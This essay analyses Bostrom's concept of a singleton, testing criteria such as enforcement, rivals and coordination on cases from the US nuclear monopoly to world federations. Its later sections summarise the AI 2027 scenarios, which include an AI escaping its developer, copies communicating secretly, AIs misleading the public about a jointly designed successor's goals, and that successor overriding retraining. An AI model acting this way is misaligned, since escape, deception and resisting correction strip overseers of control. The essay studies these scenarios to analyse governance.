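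A defender could reasonably reply that the test applies only where there is a leading agency, and that this world has none. But the defender then has to say what makes an agency the leading one. Being the strongest is not enough. If one village grew to 500 people and built a wall nobody could breach, it would be the strongest and safest place in the world but still govern only itself. To lead in the relevant sense, it would need something like the other power on Bostrom's list, effective control over the major features of the domain.

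A great power could be in much the same position as the walled village. Monteiro emphasizes that unipolarity describes how power is distributed, not what the strongest state does with it. That state could choose "disengagement" and let others change borders, alliances and the balance of power as they like. He expects the other states would then fight more wars among themselves. Nobody could defeat the strongest state, but the others would settle the world's affairs without it.

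### A government that a faction could seize

Suppose that one government rules the entire world but could not stop its palace guard from seizing the capital at any time. If a singleton must be able to prevent internal threats, this world is not one, even though nobody outside the government decides anything of importance.

That seems too strict. If the guard staged its coup, new rulers would give orders through the same ministries to the same population. There would be one agency before the coup and one after it, though perhaps not during it. The guard could remove the people in charge, and perhaps thwart everything they want to achieve, without creating a second government.

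If the guard could instead seize one continent and hold it against the rest, success would leave two independent governments. But the possibility of a split does not mean that the world has already split, just as a country with a discontented province is still one country as long as the province obeys.

A faction's power can affect decisions before the faction uses it. Suppose the government clears every major decision with the commander of the guard because it fears what he would do otherwise. He then takes part in decisions at the highest level, whatever his official rank. If he and the government have a settled way of resolving disagreements, they might form a single agency with two parts, like a parliament with two chambers. But if each concedes only as much as fear forces it to, they are two agencies bargaining, and the world is multipolar even though only one of them is officially a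 government.

A single agency can still be vulnerable to internal overthrow. A democratic republic even allows one kind of internal challenge by design, because the opposition can remove the governing party at the next election.

Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution might deal with a threat like the guard. Many coups succeed because essential supporters, such as the army, either launch them or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did the work of those supporters, that kind of coup would no longer be possible. The government would be far more secure and might last far longer, but it would be no more a single agency than before.

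### An advantage left unused

KatjaGrace asks separately whether a leading AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. The usual historical example is 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only nuclear power. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article based on a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes two ways the United States might have used its monopoly.

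One option was to threaten the Soviet Union with a nuclear attack, and carry it out if necessary, before the Soviets could build a bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell supported preventive war at times, and the mathematician John von Neumann was a prominent advocate. The other option was to build a world authority around the monopoly. Under one version of this, the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would have handed its nuclear capacity to an international agency, and no country could have vetoed the penalties for breaking the agency's rules. The plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the Soviet side would be outvoted.

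It is doubtful that the United States had a decisive advantage. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, JoshuaFox suggested that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it and might have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Monteiro's account of the period supports Lumifer. He does not count those years as unipolar, because the Soviet Union's superior conventional forces in Europe and Asia balanced American power.

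Dialogue Review's reasons for restraint would apply even to a country with a clearer lead. Governments rarely stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. The death and suffering from bombing twenty cities would have been appalling. A coalition also has to worry about what happens after it wins. If 60 per cent of a population can disenfranchise the other 40 per cent, a faction with 31 per cent may then be able to do the same to its remaining allies, and so on. Bostrom thinks these considerations would restrain a superintelligent machine much less. The worry about factions is also a reason to doubt that such a coalition is a single agent.

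An imaginary case avoids the doubts about historical ones. Suppose an inventor has a device that can disable every weapon on Earth except her own. Nobody could stop her from using it, but she hasn't used it, and the world's governments carry on as usual.

There is a good case for calling this world a singleton already. The inventor could overrule any government, and no government could overrule her, which seems to put her alone at the highest level. Bostrom's barely noticeable machine is a singleton even though it rarely intervenes, so it would be odd to disqualify her because she has not intervened yet. Every government's independence also depends on her leaving the device where it is.

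But being able to take control is different from having it. The device would win a war, but the inventor would still need officials, courts and some way of learning what was going on before she could govern. If she waits, another inventor may build a similar device, much as the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949. Bostrom points out that a leader could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, but the inventor would have to use the device to do that.

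*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes the more radical proposal that an actor who would never use a decisive strategic advantage does not have one. On this definition, an actor needs both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop its own. A plague that killed 99 per cent of humanity might give an advantage to an immune terrorist group, but not to a democracy that would never release it.

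This is a sensible way to assess threats, but it leaves no convenient term for an actor that could dominate the world and chooses not to. It seems better to use "advantage" for the ability alone. Willingness still affects who is at the highest level, as it did with the generals who would go home when dismissed, so whether the world is already a singleton depends on why the device's holder has not used it.

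If the inventor has resolved never to use the device, even to stop a war that horrifies her, governments have the final say and the world is as multipolar as it was before she built it. Suppose instead that she follows the news closely and is ready to act, but has so far found nothing she could not accept. Governments have then been deciding within limits she sets, whether or not they know she exists. If she has views on most major issues and could use the device to impose them, she is probably already the world's single decision-making agency. If she would act only to stop a nuclear war, she is more like the satellites that destroyed nuclear rockets, except that she could change her mind.

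## The ability to solve global coordination problems

The inventor's device would matter to other people mainly because she could use it to do things like end a war that neither side dared to end alone. Bostrom is interested in singletons for much the same reason. He groups republics, dictators, machines and moral codes together because he thinks they can all solve global coordination problems, an ability he later called their defining characteristic. The coordination test uses that ability as its only criterion, regardless of how a world acquires it.

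The test gives sensible answers in several cases that were difficult for the other tests. A world republic can pass it even though its citizens want different things. The thousand villages fail because nobody could stop the villages upstream from draining the river. The world with the satellites also fails, because the satellites deal with only one problem.

### The problems Bostrom had in mind

Bostrom names four problems that a world with many independent agencies at the top may be unable to solve. Arms races, the most familiar of these, are costly even if they never lead to war. To end one, each side has to stop building weapons and be confident that the other has stopped too.

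A race to colonise space might be harder to stop. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, each has a reason to burn more fuel to get there sooner. In Robin Hanson's model, such a race, without a singleton, would burn up the resources that everyone could have shared. In a 2008 blog debate reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions one remedy, a central system of property rights that would sell the universe to the highest bidder. The system would have to exist before the first ships left, or travel with them, because nobody could catch a fast enough ship to tell its crew about a new law.

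Extreme inequality is a less obvious coordination problem because whoever ends up with everything is not worse off, but it can be one before the winner is known. Suppose ten states have equal chances of being first to a technology worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the rest. If each spends 2 on the race, each can expect 10 − 2 = 8. A joint project that splits the benefits equally might cost each state only 1 and leave each with 9 for certain. All ten should prefer the joint project before the race, but a state that had already won would have no selfish reason to share.

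Yudkowsky points out that an agreement among states to share discoveries might fail at the last step, because a state with a discovery that would let it take over the world could leave the agreement. To prevent this, the states would have to give up the power to leave. Bostrom adds that a state that took over might form a singleton, but that a singleton created in advance could have distributed the benefits more equally.

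His last example is evolution. Competition might favour people who give up everything their ancestors valued in order to multiply faster. A singleton could change which traits help people leave more descendants, perhaps by taxing large families heavily, but even a few exceptions could defeat the policy. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 families stay the same size and one doubles every generation. After ten generations, that one family has grown into 1,024 and outnumbers all the rest.

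Some global disasters are not coordination problems. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead shown a 1 per cent chance, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait, which would have been a coordination failure. If all the countries involved had agreed that the risk was worth taking, and had been wrong, it would have been bad luck, and a singleton could make the same mistake.

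### An arms race in numbers

In a hypothetical example, A and B are neighbouring states. As long as neither has missiles, both are secure and prosperous, which is worth 10 to each. Missiles cost 4, and a state that has them can extort 6 from a neighbour that does not. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A does not arm | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A arms | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

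A gains 2 by arming whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore arm and get 6 each, when they could have had 10 each if neither had armed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and there are at least three ways out of it.

An emperor could conquer both states and impose a fine of 3 on any state that builds missiles. Arming would then leave a state 1 worse off, so neither would arm and the emperor would never collect a fine. Even if he taxed each state 3 for his own pleasure, both would still have 7, which is better than the arms race.

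The states could also make a binding agreement in which each deposits 3 with a neutral bank and loses the deposit if inspectors find missiles. The arithmetic is the same as with the emperor's fine. If the inspectors missed half of all violations, the deposit would have to be more than 4. But the bank has no other power over the two governments, which still decide everything else for themselves.

The people of each state could also come to care about their neighbours. Suppose A values B's welfare at 0.4 of its own. If B does not arm, A values restraint at 10 + 4 = 14 and arming at 12 + 1.6 = 13.6. If B does arm, the figures are 8.8 for restraint and 8.4 for arming. A therefore does better not to arm in either case, and so does B if it gives A's welfare the same weight. Bostrom makes a similar point about a world in which whoever launched a nuclear attack first would survive almost unharmed.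 He writes that this world would be much less alarming if the rival states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

The arms race ends in all three cases, so we cannot tell from its end alone whether the two states had one ruler, a treaty or mutual goodwill. Yet the emperor's world has a single agency at the top, while Finland and Sweden are clearly two countries.

A change in circumstances might reveal the difference. If the price of missiles fell from 4 to 3, a state would gain 3 by arming. The neighbour would still lose 6, but A counts this as only 2.4, so the friendly states would now arm. The emperor could simply raise the fine, but the treaty partners could raise the deposit only if they both agreed in time.

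For a similar reason, Bostrom doubts that making people more altruistic would protect the world. He imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the population takes it. Suppose that most people would refuse to take it for savings of up to 1 per cent of their income, and that a dramatic increase in altruism raised this limit to 2 per cent. The increase would prevent the disaster if the action saved each person 1.5 per cent, but not if it saved them 3 per cent. A world can therefore solve one coordination problem and fail to solve a slightly harder one.

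### "We are already in a singleton"

The breadth of Bostrom's definition of a singleton drew criticism in the comments on *Singletons Rule OK*, which Yudkowsky posted on 30 November 2008 during his debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky had argued that many agents able to attack one another would waste huge resources on defence and deterrence. He also feared that a sadist might one day fill a private star system with captive minds and torture them where no one could stop it.

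A reader called Russell thought that a hundred of the sadist's neighbours could deal with him by pointing star-powered lasers at him and ordering him to stop. Another reader, Carl (almost certainly Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate), replied that one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton was a "broadly shared moral code with provisions for its propagation and defense". Carl doubted that such a code would last if punishers lost resources by punishing offenders, because evolution would favour those who didn't punish. Russell answered that punishers could recover their losses by seizing the offender's resources. He added that if "singleton" was as broad as Carl suggested, "then we are already in a singleton", and nobody would object to keeping that feature of today's world.

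Russell's last remark suggests an argument that the concept is trivial:

1. Any world with a widely shared moral code that people are prepared to defend is a singleton.
2. Today's world has such a code, at least on matters like murder and slavery.
3. So today's world is a singleton.
4. If today's world is a singleton, predicting that humanity will eventually form one tells us nothing about the future.

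The first premise is Carl's summary of Bostrom's example, and it leaves out the condition that the code must coordinate people's behaviour. A shared disapproval of murder does not do this. But Russell could restate the objection in terms of coordination, because today's world solves some global coordination problems. For example, only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons from spreading.

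The 2014 wording requires a singleton to be able to solve all major global coordination problems. Today's world fails this condition. At the peak in 1986, the two superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them. Bostrom estimates that eliminating all or most of them could also have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

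If a singleton must be able to solve all global coordination problems, a world with no such problems passes the test automatically. The world of ten thousand years ago might have passed, because scattered bands of hunter-gatherers had few problems, if any, that needed the whole world to act together. To exclude such a world, defenders of the test have to count problems that could arise as well as those that already have. But no government could solve every conceivable problem, so they have to limit the test to problems that a world might realistically face, and people will disagree about which those are.

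A defender can also require the ability to be reliable. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but some historians of the Cold War attribute this largely to luck. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for the next 73 years would still have been 48 per cent (0.99^73 ≈ 0.48). A long peace therefore does not show that the world has a reliable way of keeping it.

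These two replies defeat the argument as it applies to the present. They also make the coordination test more like the enforcement test, because a solution is reliable only if it survives when someone has a strong reason to abandon it. The friendly states had no way to ensure this once missiles became cheaper. But even with both replies, a world could pass the coordination test and have more than one agency at the top. If A and B always managed to negotiate a new treaty in time, however strong the temptation, they could solve all their problems reliably and remain two governments.

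### Whose ability is it?

In one sense, A and B could have solved their problem all along. Each was free not to build missiles, and if neither had built any, both would have had 10. Every coordination problem can be solved in this sense, because by definition some joint choice would be better for everyone. If "able" means only this, every world passes the test, including one in the middle of a nuclear war.

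We usually mean more than this when we say that someone can do something. A woman can swim if she would stay afloat when she tried. To apply this idea to a world, we need to know who would be trying. If A alone tries to end the arms race, it disarms and gets 4. If the emperor tries, he succeeds. A and B might succeed by trying together, but two states can try together only if they have a way to act as a group.

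The coordination test therefore cannot replace an account of agency.

An agency could have this ability without ever using it, as with the power to enforce. Bostrom considers a world that builds an intense surveillance system in advance but leaves most of it unused until a dangerous invention appears, though he warns that the system might tempt an oppressive government. Such a world would have the ability from the start. Pablo's wording on the EA Forum about behaving like a coherent agent is a poor test for such cases, because an unused ability may not affect anyone's behaviour.

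To be able to solve a global coordination problem, a world needs somebody in a position to make the decision. A town with a full reservoir and a thousand buckets has the means to put out a large fire, but it will still burn down if nobody can organise a line of people to pass the buckets. Similarly, a world might have enough ships, inspectors and money to save its fisheries but no way of deciding to use them. It would be misleading to say that such a world can solve the problem.

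### Is it true by definition?

One reason Bostrom gives for wanting a good singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. If the ability to solve them is what makes something a singleton, this reason only restates the definition. He also predicts that support for a singleton could grow "if a singleton is indeed needed to solve the coordination problems", which suggests that one might not be needed. But if any world that could solve them counted as a singleton, one would always be needed, whatever the world's institutions were like.

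Defining a thing by what it can do is often harmless. If a clock is defined as a device for telling the time, it is trivial that clocks tell the time, but we can still ask whether a particular box of gears is a clock. Similarly, someone who defined singletons by their ability to solve global coordination problems could still ask whether a world republic would be one. It might not be, because a permanently deadlocked parliament might leave it unable to stop an arms race between its own provinces. The definition would then exclude some world governments because they governed badly, even if nobody else was governing.

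The alternative is to define a singleton by its structure alone and treat its ability to solve coordination problems as a prediction, which could be false. The LessWrong entry takes this approach. It attributes the ability only to a "suitable" singleton and adds that the problems "would not otherwise be solvable". Both claims need an argument, because a singleton might be too incompetent or too hostile to solve the problems, and independent states might solve them without one.

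Yudkowsky left room for the second possibility. In *Singletons Rule OK*, as Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint it, he wrote that a satisfactory future seemed to require, "if not a singleton, the existence of certain stable global properties". These included an end to the race for resources in space and some way of preventing secret torture. He preferred a singleton to a world of many competing powers, but he wanted it to ensure that certain things never happened anywhere. Someone could share that aim without minding whether one agency or many achieved it.

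### More or less able

Bostrom's later work suggests a version of the test that allows for degrees. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, and the world has no reliable way to solve its coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

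Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world would need a strong but narrow capacity for global governance. The world would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, control the development of exceptionally dangerous technologies, and manage the worst cases in which everyone gains by damaging a shared resource. It would not have to make states cooperate on much else, nor would it have to use only legitimate means. On this argument, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency.

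A world could have part of this capacity. It might be able to regulate fishing but not weapons, or keep a treaty in quiet times but not in a crisis. It might also be too slow. If it took thirty years to solve any coordination problem, it could not respond in time to a danger that was five years away. Bostrom notes that governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up the institutions, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

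Even a very high capacity for global coordination would leave some dangers. If one person could make a virus that killed billions, perfect agreement between governments would not be enough, because some state would also have to find that person in time. Bostrom treats this as a separate capacity, which he calls preventive policing. A high degree of preventive policing would not ensure global coordination either, since states with perfect control over their own citizens could still go to war with one another.

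To decide whether a world is a singleton, we have to choose how much capacity to solve coordination problems is enough, and Bostrom's argument implies that this threshold depends on technology. Suppose a treaty has kept the peace between two nuclear powers for decades, partly because neither could find the other's submarines. Then an engineer discovers a cheap way to track them, and the treaty can no longer outweigh the temptation to strike first. If the coordination test were the whole criterion, the world might have stopped being a singleton on the day of the discovery, although neither government had yet heard about it or changed its decisions.

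## Borderline arrangements sorted by the tests

The tests disagree on many cases, such as a treaty that an invention has just made obsolete. The table below applies the tests to ten arrangements. The first column of answers shows whether each arrangement meets the minimum for group agency, which requires the world to have positions of its own on the major issues, a way to settle them when its members disagree, and some means of acting on them.

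| Arrangement | Decides as a group agent | Shared goals | Enforcement | No rivals | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation stronger than its members | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federation that some members can defy | Depends | No | No | No | Depends |
| Deadlocked world government | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| World divided by promise alone | No | No | No | No | Depends |
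| World divided, with a binding enforcer | Depends | No | Yes | Yes | Depends |
| Two AIs replaced by a joint successor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universal moral code | Depends | No | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Machines with identical values | Depends | Yes | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Irrevocable automatic treaty | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| World market | No | No | No | No | No |

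"Depends" means the short description leaves out details needed to answer. The answer under "No rivals" is no when there is no leading agency.

Only the joint successor passes every test, and only the market fails them all. Each of the other eight passes some tests and fails others, at least when its details are filled in certain ways. The shared-goals test differs from the rest most often. A strong world federation fails it, even though such a federation is close to Bostrom's own example of a world republic, and machines that may have no contact with one another pass it.

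### A federation whose members keep armies or vetoes

Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, argues that a democratic world state is possible and desirable. His republic would make binding rules on an important range of issues, use force to uphold them when necessary, and collect some form of tax. Unlike Weber, he does not think a state needs a monopoly of force, or of law-making or taxation. Member countries could keep some control over each, as long as the republic had enough authority and resources to protect people from one another's power.

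Citizens would also deal with the republic directly, not only through their national governments, which would help it act independently. If it had to ask national governments for all its money, a large member could cripple it by refusing to pay.

Separating powers among a president, a parliament and a court is not much of a problem in itself, because they can be parts of one agency if they all accept the same rule about who decides what. Separating powers by subject is riskier. Suppose one world authority has the final say on coal, another has it on aid, and nothing connects them. Most people would like to ban coal if the miners get compensation, but would rather keep coal than ban it without compensation. If the coal authority bans coal and the aid authority spends its money on something else, the world gets a result that most people wanted to avoid.

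Political scientists call such preferences nonseparable, because what people want on one issue depends on what happens on another. Koenig-Archibugi discusses them when he compares his republic with "polycentric" democracy, in which many bodies make decisions without an overarching structure. He argues that the republic would be better at turning people's preferences about global policy into collective decisions. The coal and aid authorities are two agencies, even though neither could fight the other, because nobody can decide both subjects together.

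His republic is also federal. National and local governments would take most decisions, and the centre could not take over their powers on its own. Each country might therefore have the final say on its schools. That hardly matters to whether the world is a singleton, but it would matter if each country also had the final say on laboratories that could make dangerous viruses. If two-thirds of the members could amend the constitution and bind the rest, the federation could take control of the laboratories when it needed to, and it would pass the coordination test. But if no country could lose a power without its own consent, one reluctant country could keep its laboratories open, and the world would have a single agency for some major issues but not for this one.

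Kant wrote, in a remark that Koenig-Archibugi quotes, that no individual state in a world republic would have enough forces to fight it, which suggests a limit on the members' armies. Suppose the republic has 30 army divisions and each of its ten members has 10. The republic meets Kant's condition because it outnumbers any one member three to one, but four members together have 40 divisions. If the four could win together but have not organized, the republic has no rival yet, just as the palace guard was not a second government before its coup. If they have a joint command and regularly refuse the republic's orders together, they are an effective rival, even with no more soldiers than before. A single member with nuclear submarines might not need allies to be a rival.

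The importance of a veto depends on what happens after a member uses it. Suppose the law allows each member 100 missiles, and one member vetoes a proposal to reduce the limit to 50. The old limit still binds everyone, including the member that vetoed the change, so the federation is still making and enforcing common decisions. But if that member can also veto any action against itself, it can build 200 missiles and block the response. Koenig-Archibugi quotes the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who wrote in 1946 that the veto of the Security Council's five permanent members "places them above the law of the United Nations". Kelsen was complaining that this was autocratic, but it also means that the United Nations cannot overrule the five. A world federation that copied the arrangement would be unable to overrule its own privileged members.

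A federation of this weaker kind may still debate, pass laws and carry them out wherever its strongest members agree. Whether it is an agent, and whether it can solve coordination problems, depends on how often they agree and on what. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that the basic features of a state already exist in rudimentary form globally, since international organisations, and perhaps individual states, may lawfully intervene against governments that commit aggression or genocide. Koenig-Archibugi replies that taking part in such enforcement is still essentially voluntary, while a state's enforcement of its laws is not supposed to be. Whether a federation is a singleton therefore depends on the enforcement test. Its members can keep armies and vetoes as long as these don't let any member get away with refusing a decision on something important.

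Even a strong universal republic might not be a singleton at first, because Koenig-Archibugi does not require it to start out covering the whole world. It must be open to every population that wants to join and sends freely elected representatives, and it must be able to protect its citizens from outsiders. A republic of 150 countries could meet both conditions while 50 others remained independent. If it could repel their attacks but not overrule their governments, it would be a state in a multipolar world.

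### A supreme government that cannot decide

Suppose a world government has no rivals and an unbeatable army, but every new law and budget change needs the approval of two chambers that have agreed on nothing for years. Courts and police still enforce the old laws, and officials still collect taxes at the old rates. The government therefore passes the enforcement and no-rivals tests. It fails the coordination test because, if the provinces began an arms race, the chambers could not agree on how to stop it.

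The deadlock also weakens both of the powers Bostrom expects of a singleton. The government can collect existing taxes but cannot change them, so its control over taxation is only partly effective. Its security depends on the army's standing orders. If the generals may put down a rebellion without asking the chambers, the government is safe. If every deployment needs a vote, a few hundred rebels could take over a province because the deadlocked chambers would not send in the army, even though it could defeat any rebellion.

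Whether the government is still an agent depends on how far the deadlock extends. A woman who cannot decide whether to leave her job is still one person, and she keeps the job in the meantime. Likewise, a government that cannot agree about coal but still passes budgets and responds to epidemics is a single agency that governs badly. If the chambers cannot agree on anything, only the old laws and the officials who apply them remain. This resembles the case of the satellites that destroyed nuclear rockets on a larger scale, except that an election or a change of mind might end the deadlock. Whether the arrangement is a singleton therefore depends on whether the government is still a group agent, and there may be no exact point at which it stops being one.

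A deadlock at the top can also let others make the decisions. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, has two endings. In one, a committee of 10 to 20 American technology executives and officials controls the most powerful AIs, and every member must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. If each member independently had a 95 per cent chance of approving a particular change, a committee of 10 would approve it about 60 per cent of the time and a committee of 20 about 36 per cent.

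Congress could do little against a committee that turned all the AIs against it. But if the committee were divided, neither side could use the AIs for itself, so Congress might gain real influence. Provinces could gain influence in the same way if a world government were deadlocked. If they began to make their own weapons policies, and the police had no instructions to stop them, the government would no longer pass the enforcement test, and the world would have become multipolar without any change in the law.

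### Two powers that divide the world

In another imaginary world, North rules 60 per cent of the territory, South rules 40 per cent, and each promises to leave the other alone. A war would destroy a tenth of everything, and the winner would take the rest. If North has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 0.6 × 90 = 54 from a war, which is less than the 60 it already has. South can expect 0.4 × 90 = 36, which is less than its 40. Neither attacks, although only self-interest keeps them to their promise.

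Then South invents a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 50 per cent. It can now expect 45 from a war, so it does better to fight unless North gives up some territory. North can also expect 45, so it would rather accept any share above 45 than fight. They might move the border and avoid a war, but the next invention could start the argument again.

North and South are clearly two agencies. Each makes the final decisions in its own part of the world, and each can resist the other. They have no common decision procedure, they need not share goals, and no third party can hold them to the agreement. Like the neighbouring states A and B, they might pass the coordination test by always negotiating a new treaty in time, but they would fail all the other tests.

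In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to AI 2027, three AIs divide the resources of space. Deep-2 has great influence over the Chinese government, Agent-4 has escaped from the American company that built it, and Elara-3 works for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world by force. They settle for a deal that gives Deep-2 half of space and Agent-4 and Elara-3 a quarter each.

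For the first few months, only inspection and the threat of war enforce the deal. Governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies try to keep hidden computing power below 5 per cent of the total. Inspection can reveal a breach, but the parties still have to decide how to respond, and Deep-2 and Agent-4 keep their takeover plans ready. The two sides are therefore not a single agency, even if each has good information about the other.

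Later in the scenario, a new AI called Consensus-1, which the other three designed together, runs on most of the world's AI chips and enforces the division. An enforcer like this would also change the calculation for North and South. If it could defeat either of them and cut South's chance of winning a war to 5 per cent, South could expect only 4.5 from attacking, so it would keep its 40. If the enforcer were stronger than both of them together, the world would pass the enforcement and no-rivals tests.

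This arrangement still might not be a singleton, because that depends on what the enforcer can decide. If it only stops armies from crossing the border, North and South make all the other decisions, and they would still have to negotiate their response to a comet or a virus. If it can also judge new disputes, such as one about pollution that drifts across the border, and impose a joint response to an emergency, then it governs the world while leaving each half to run most of its own affairs. The classification depends on group agency, and the coordination test gives the same answer. AI Futures Project describes Consensus-1 as an "impartial arbiter" and compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbours cannot steal from them. An arbiter has to interpret the agreement, so Consensus-1 probably does more than guard the border.

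The scenario also includes a looser union between two close allies that look like one organisation from outside but never become a single agency. Before the deal, Agent-4 and an earlier version of Deep-2 form something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working together throughout a Chinese AI company. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so they keep cooperating. When the company freezes its copies of Agent-4, Deep-2 carries on without them, and the two later receive separate shares of space.

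### Two AIs that build a joint successor

Two rivals who both want a deal may still fail to make one because neither can trust the other to keep it. This is a commitment problem. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, speculatively, that AI could solve it even for people or institutions with very different values. They could compromise on a set of goals, jointly design AI systems to pursue those goals, and give the systems enough power, including military power, to enforce the compromise.

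AI 2027 describes a version of this in its other ending. By 2029 the most powerful AIs are Agent-5 in the United States and DeepCent-2 in China, and neither cares about the people it is supposed to serve. The two countries agree to replace both with a successor, also called Consensus-1. The old AIs have designed it to pursue a compromise between their own goals, though the public believes it will help everyone to flourish. Once it has replaced them, it "has no rival".

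The replacement takes time because each side has to swap its computer chips for new ones that run the successor, while the other side verifies the swap. Suppose for simplicity that each side starts with 100 units of computing power, both swap chips at the same rate, and strength in a war depends only on computing power.

| Share of chips replaced | Agent-5 | DeepCent-2 | Consensus-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
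| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | 120 |

AI 2027 considers what would happen if one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete. That side would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already ran the successor, as well as everything on the other side. In the table, that side has 70 units against 130, so breaking the agreement is already a bad idea. But fear of losing a war also restrains rival states, which remain separate agencies. At this stage Consensus-1 has only 60 units and could not defeat either old AI without the other's help.

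Once the two sides have replaced more than a third of the chips, Consensus-1 can defeat either of the old AIs alone. The old AIs could still stop it together if both changed their minds, so it is not yet at the highest level. Once it runs on more than half of the chips, it can defeat both together. The two agencies become one at this point, not when the agreement is signed or the design is finished.

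The step to a single decision agency comes later if the old AIs can still switch off or retrain their successor. In the ending with the American committee, Consensus-1's duty to enforce its treaty overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it, and it runs on hardware that can run nothing else. If its makers instead kept a shared password that could shut it down, they would still have the final say whenever they agreed to use it, but Consensus-1 would carry on if they could not agree.

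The early stages are more dangerous when one side is much stronger. At one point in AI 2027, the American side has five times as much computing power as the Chinese side. If they started with 500 units and 100 units, the American side would still have 350 after both sides had replaced 30 per cent of their chips, while Consensus-1 and the Chinese AI together would have only 250. The stronger side would keep its advantage until 40 per cent of the chips had been replaced. A note in AI 2027 suggests replacing the most important chips first, so that a side would have much to lose by breaking the agreement even early on.

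The joint successor is the only arrangement that passes all five tests, and only when it takes over all the major decisions, as in the 2029 version. It passes the shared-goals test almost trivially, because no other powerful actor is left to disagree with it. Its makers need not have shared any goals, just as Alice and Bob did not share the goal of the robot that divided their cake. Human leaders still hold office, but many only carry out the formalities, and everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them.

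The other ending is harder to classify. The American AI Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 divide the resources of space between them, with the larger share going to the stronger side, and Consensus-1 enforces the division. AI 2027 says Consensus-1 would need only a large majority of the chips, because anyone who attacked the other country would first have to win a civil war at home. But the American committee still directs its own AIs on matters the treaty does not cover. This world is divided but has a binding enforcer, so whether it counts as a singleton again depends on how much the enforcer can decide.

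Two AIs that jointly control the world are a singleton if they merge completely, but not if they split the world and rely only on each other's promises. In the second case, as with North and South, nobody outside the coalition can challenge them, but each can still challenge the other. If an enforcer upholds the division, the classification depends on the enforcer's powers. Someone who mainly wants to know whether many AIs will go on competing could still treat a merger and a split alike, and people who could not resist either AI might notice little difference.

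The method assumes that the makers can give the successor the goals they intend. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, even the superhuman AIs are not entirely confident that they have built their deal into Consensus-1. If they had made a mistake and Consensus-1 kept all of space for itself, the compromise would have failed, but the world would still have a single decision-making agency.

### A moral code, identical machines, an automatic treaty and a market

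People can follow a universal moral code out of self-interest alone, so they need not share any final aims. The code passes the enforcement test only if it can deter even large, self-sufficient powers. If it can, whether its followers form a singleton depends on whether they count as a group agent, in which case they would have no rivals. Both their group agency and their ability to solve new coordination problems depend on whether they have a way to settle disputes about the code.

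A population of machines with identical values would pass the shared-goals test even if they never communicated. In AI 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 share a global memory bank and work together as a nearly perfect "hive mind". In the follow-up, a company locks the memory bank that the copies of Agent-4 share, to stop them communicating secretly. This leaves their values unchanged but makes it much harder for them to combine what they know or agree on a plan. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that AI systems with somewhat different experiences might have disagreements they could not resolve, and suggests that an institution could ask many of them for independent judgements and follow the majority. If such machines dominated the world, they would probably pass every test if they had a shared memory and a voting rule, but only the shared-goals test if they had neither, so the verdict again depends on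 group agency.

An irrevocable treaty with automatic verification might rely on sealed devices that check what every advanced computer chip is doing, one of the options AI 2027 describes. If the devices only report violations, the signatories still have to respond, so the treaty does not enforce itself. It passes the enforcement test only if the chips block forbidden work and nobody can get hold of others. However well it works, it still fails the group agency test, as the satellites did, because it could not respond to something new, such as a way to do the same work on ordinary computers.

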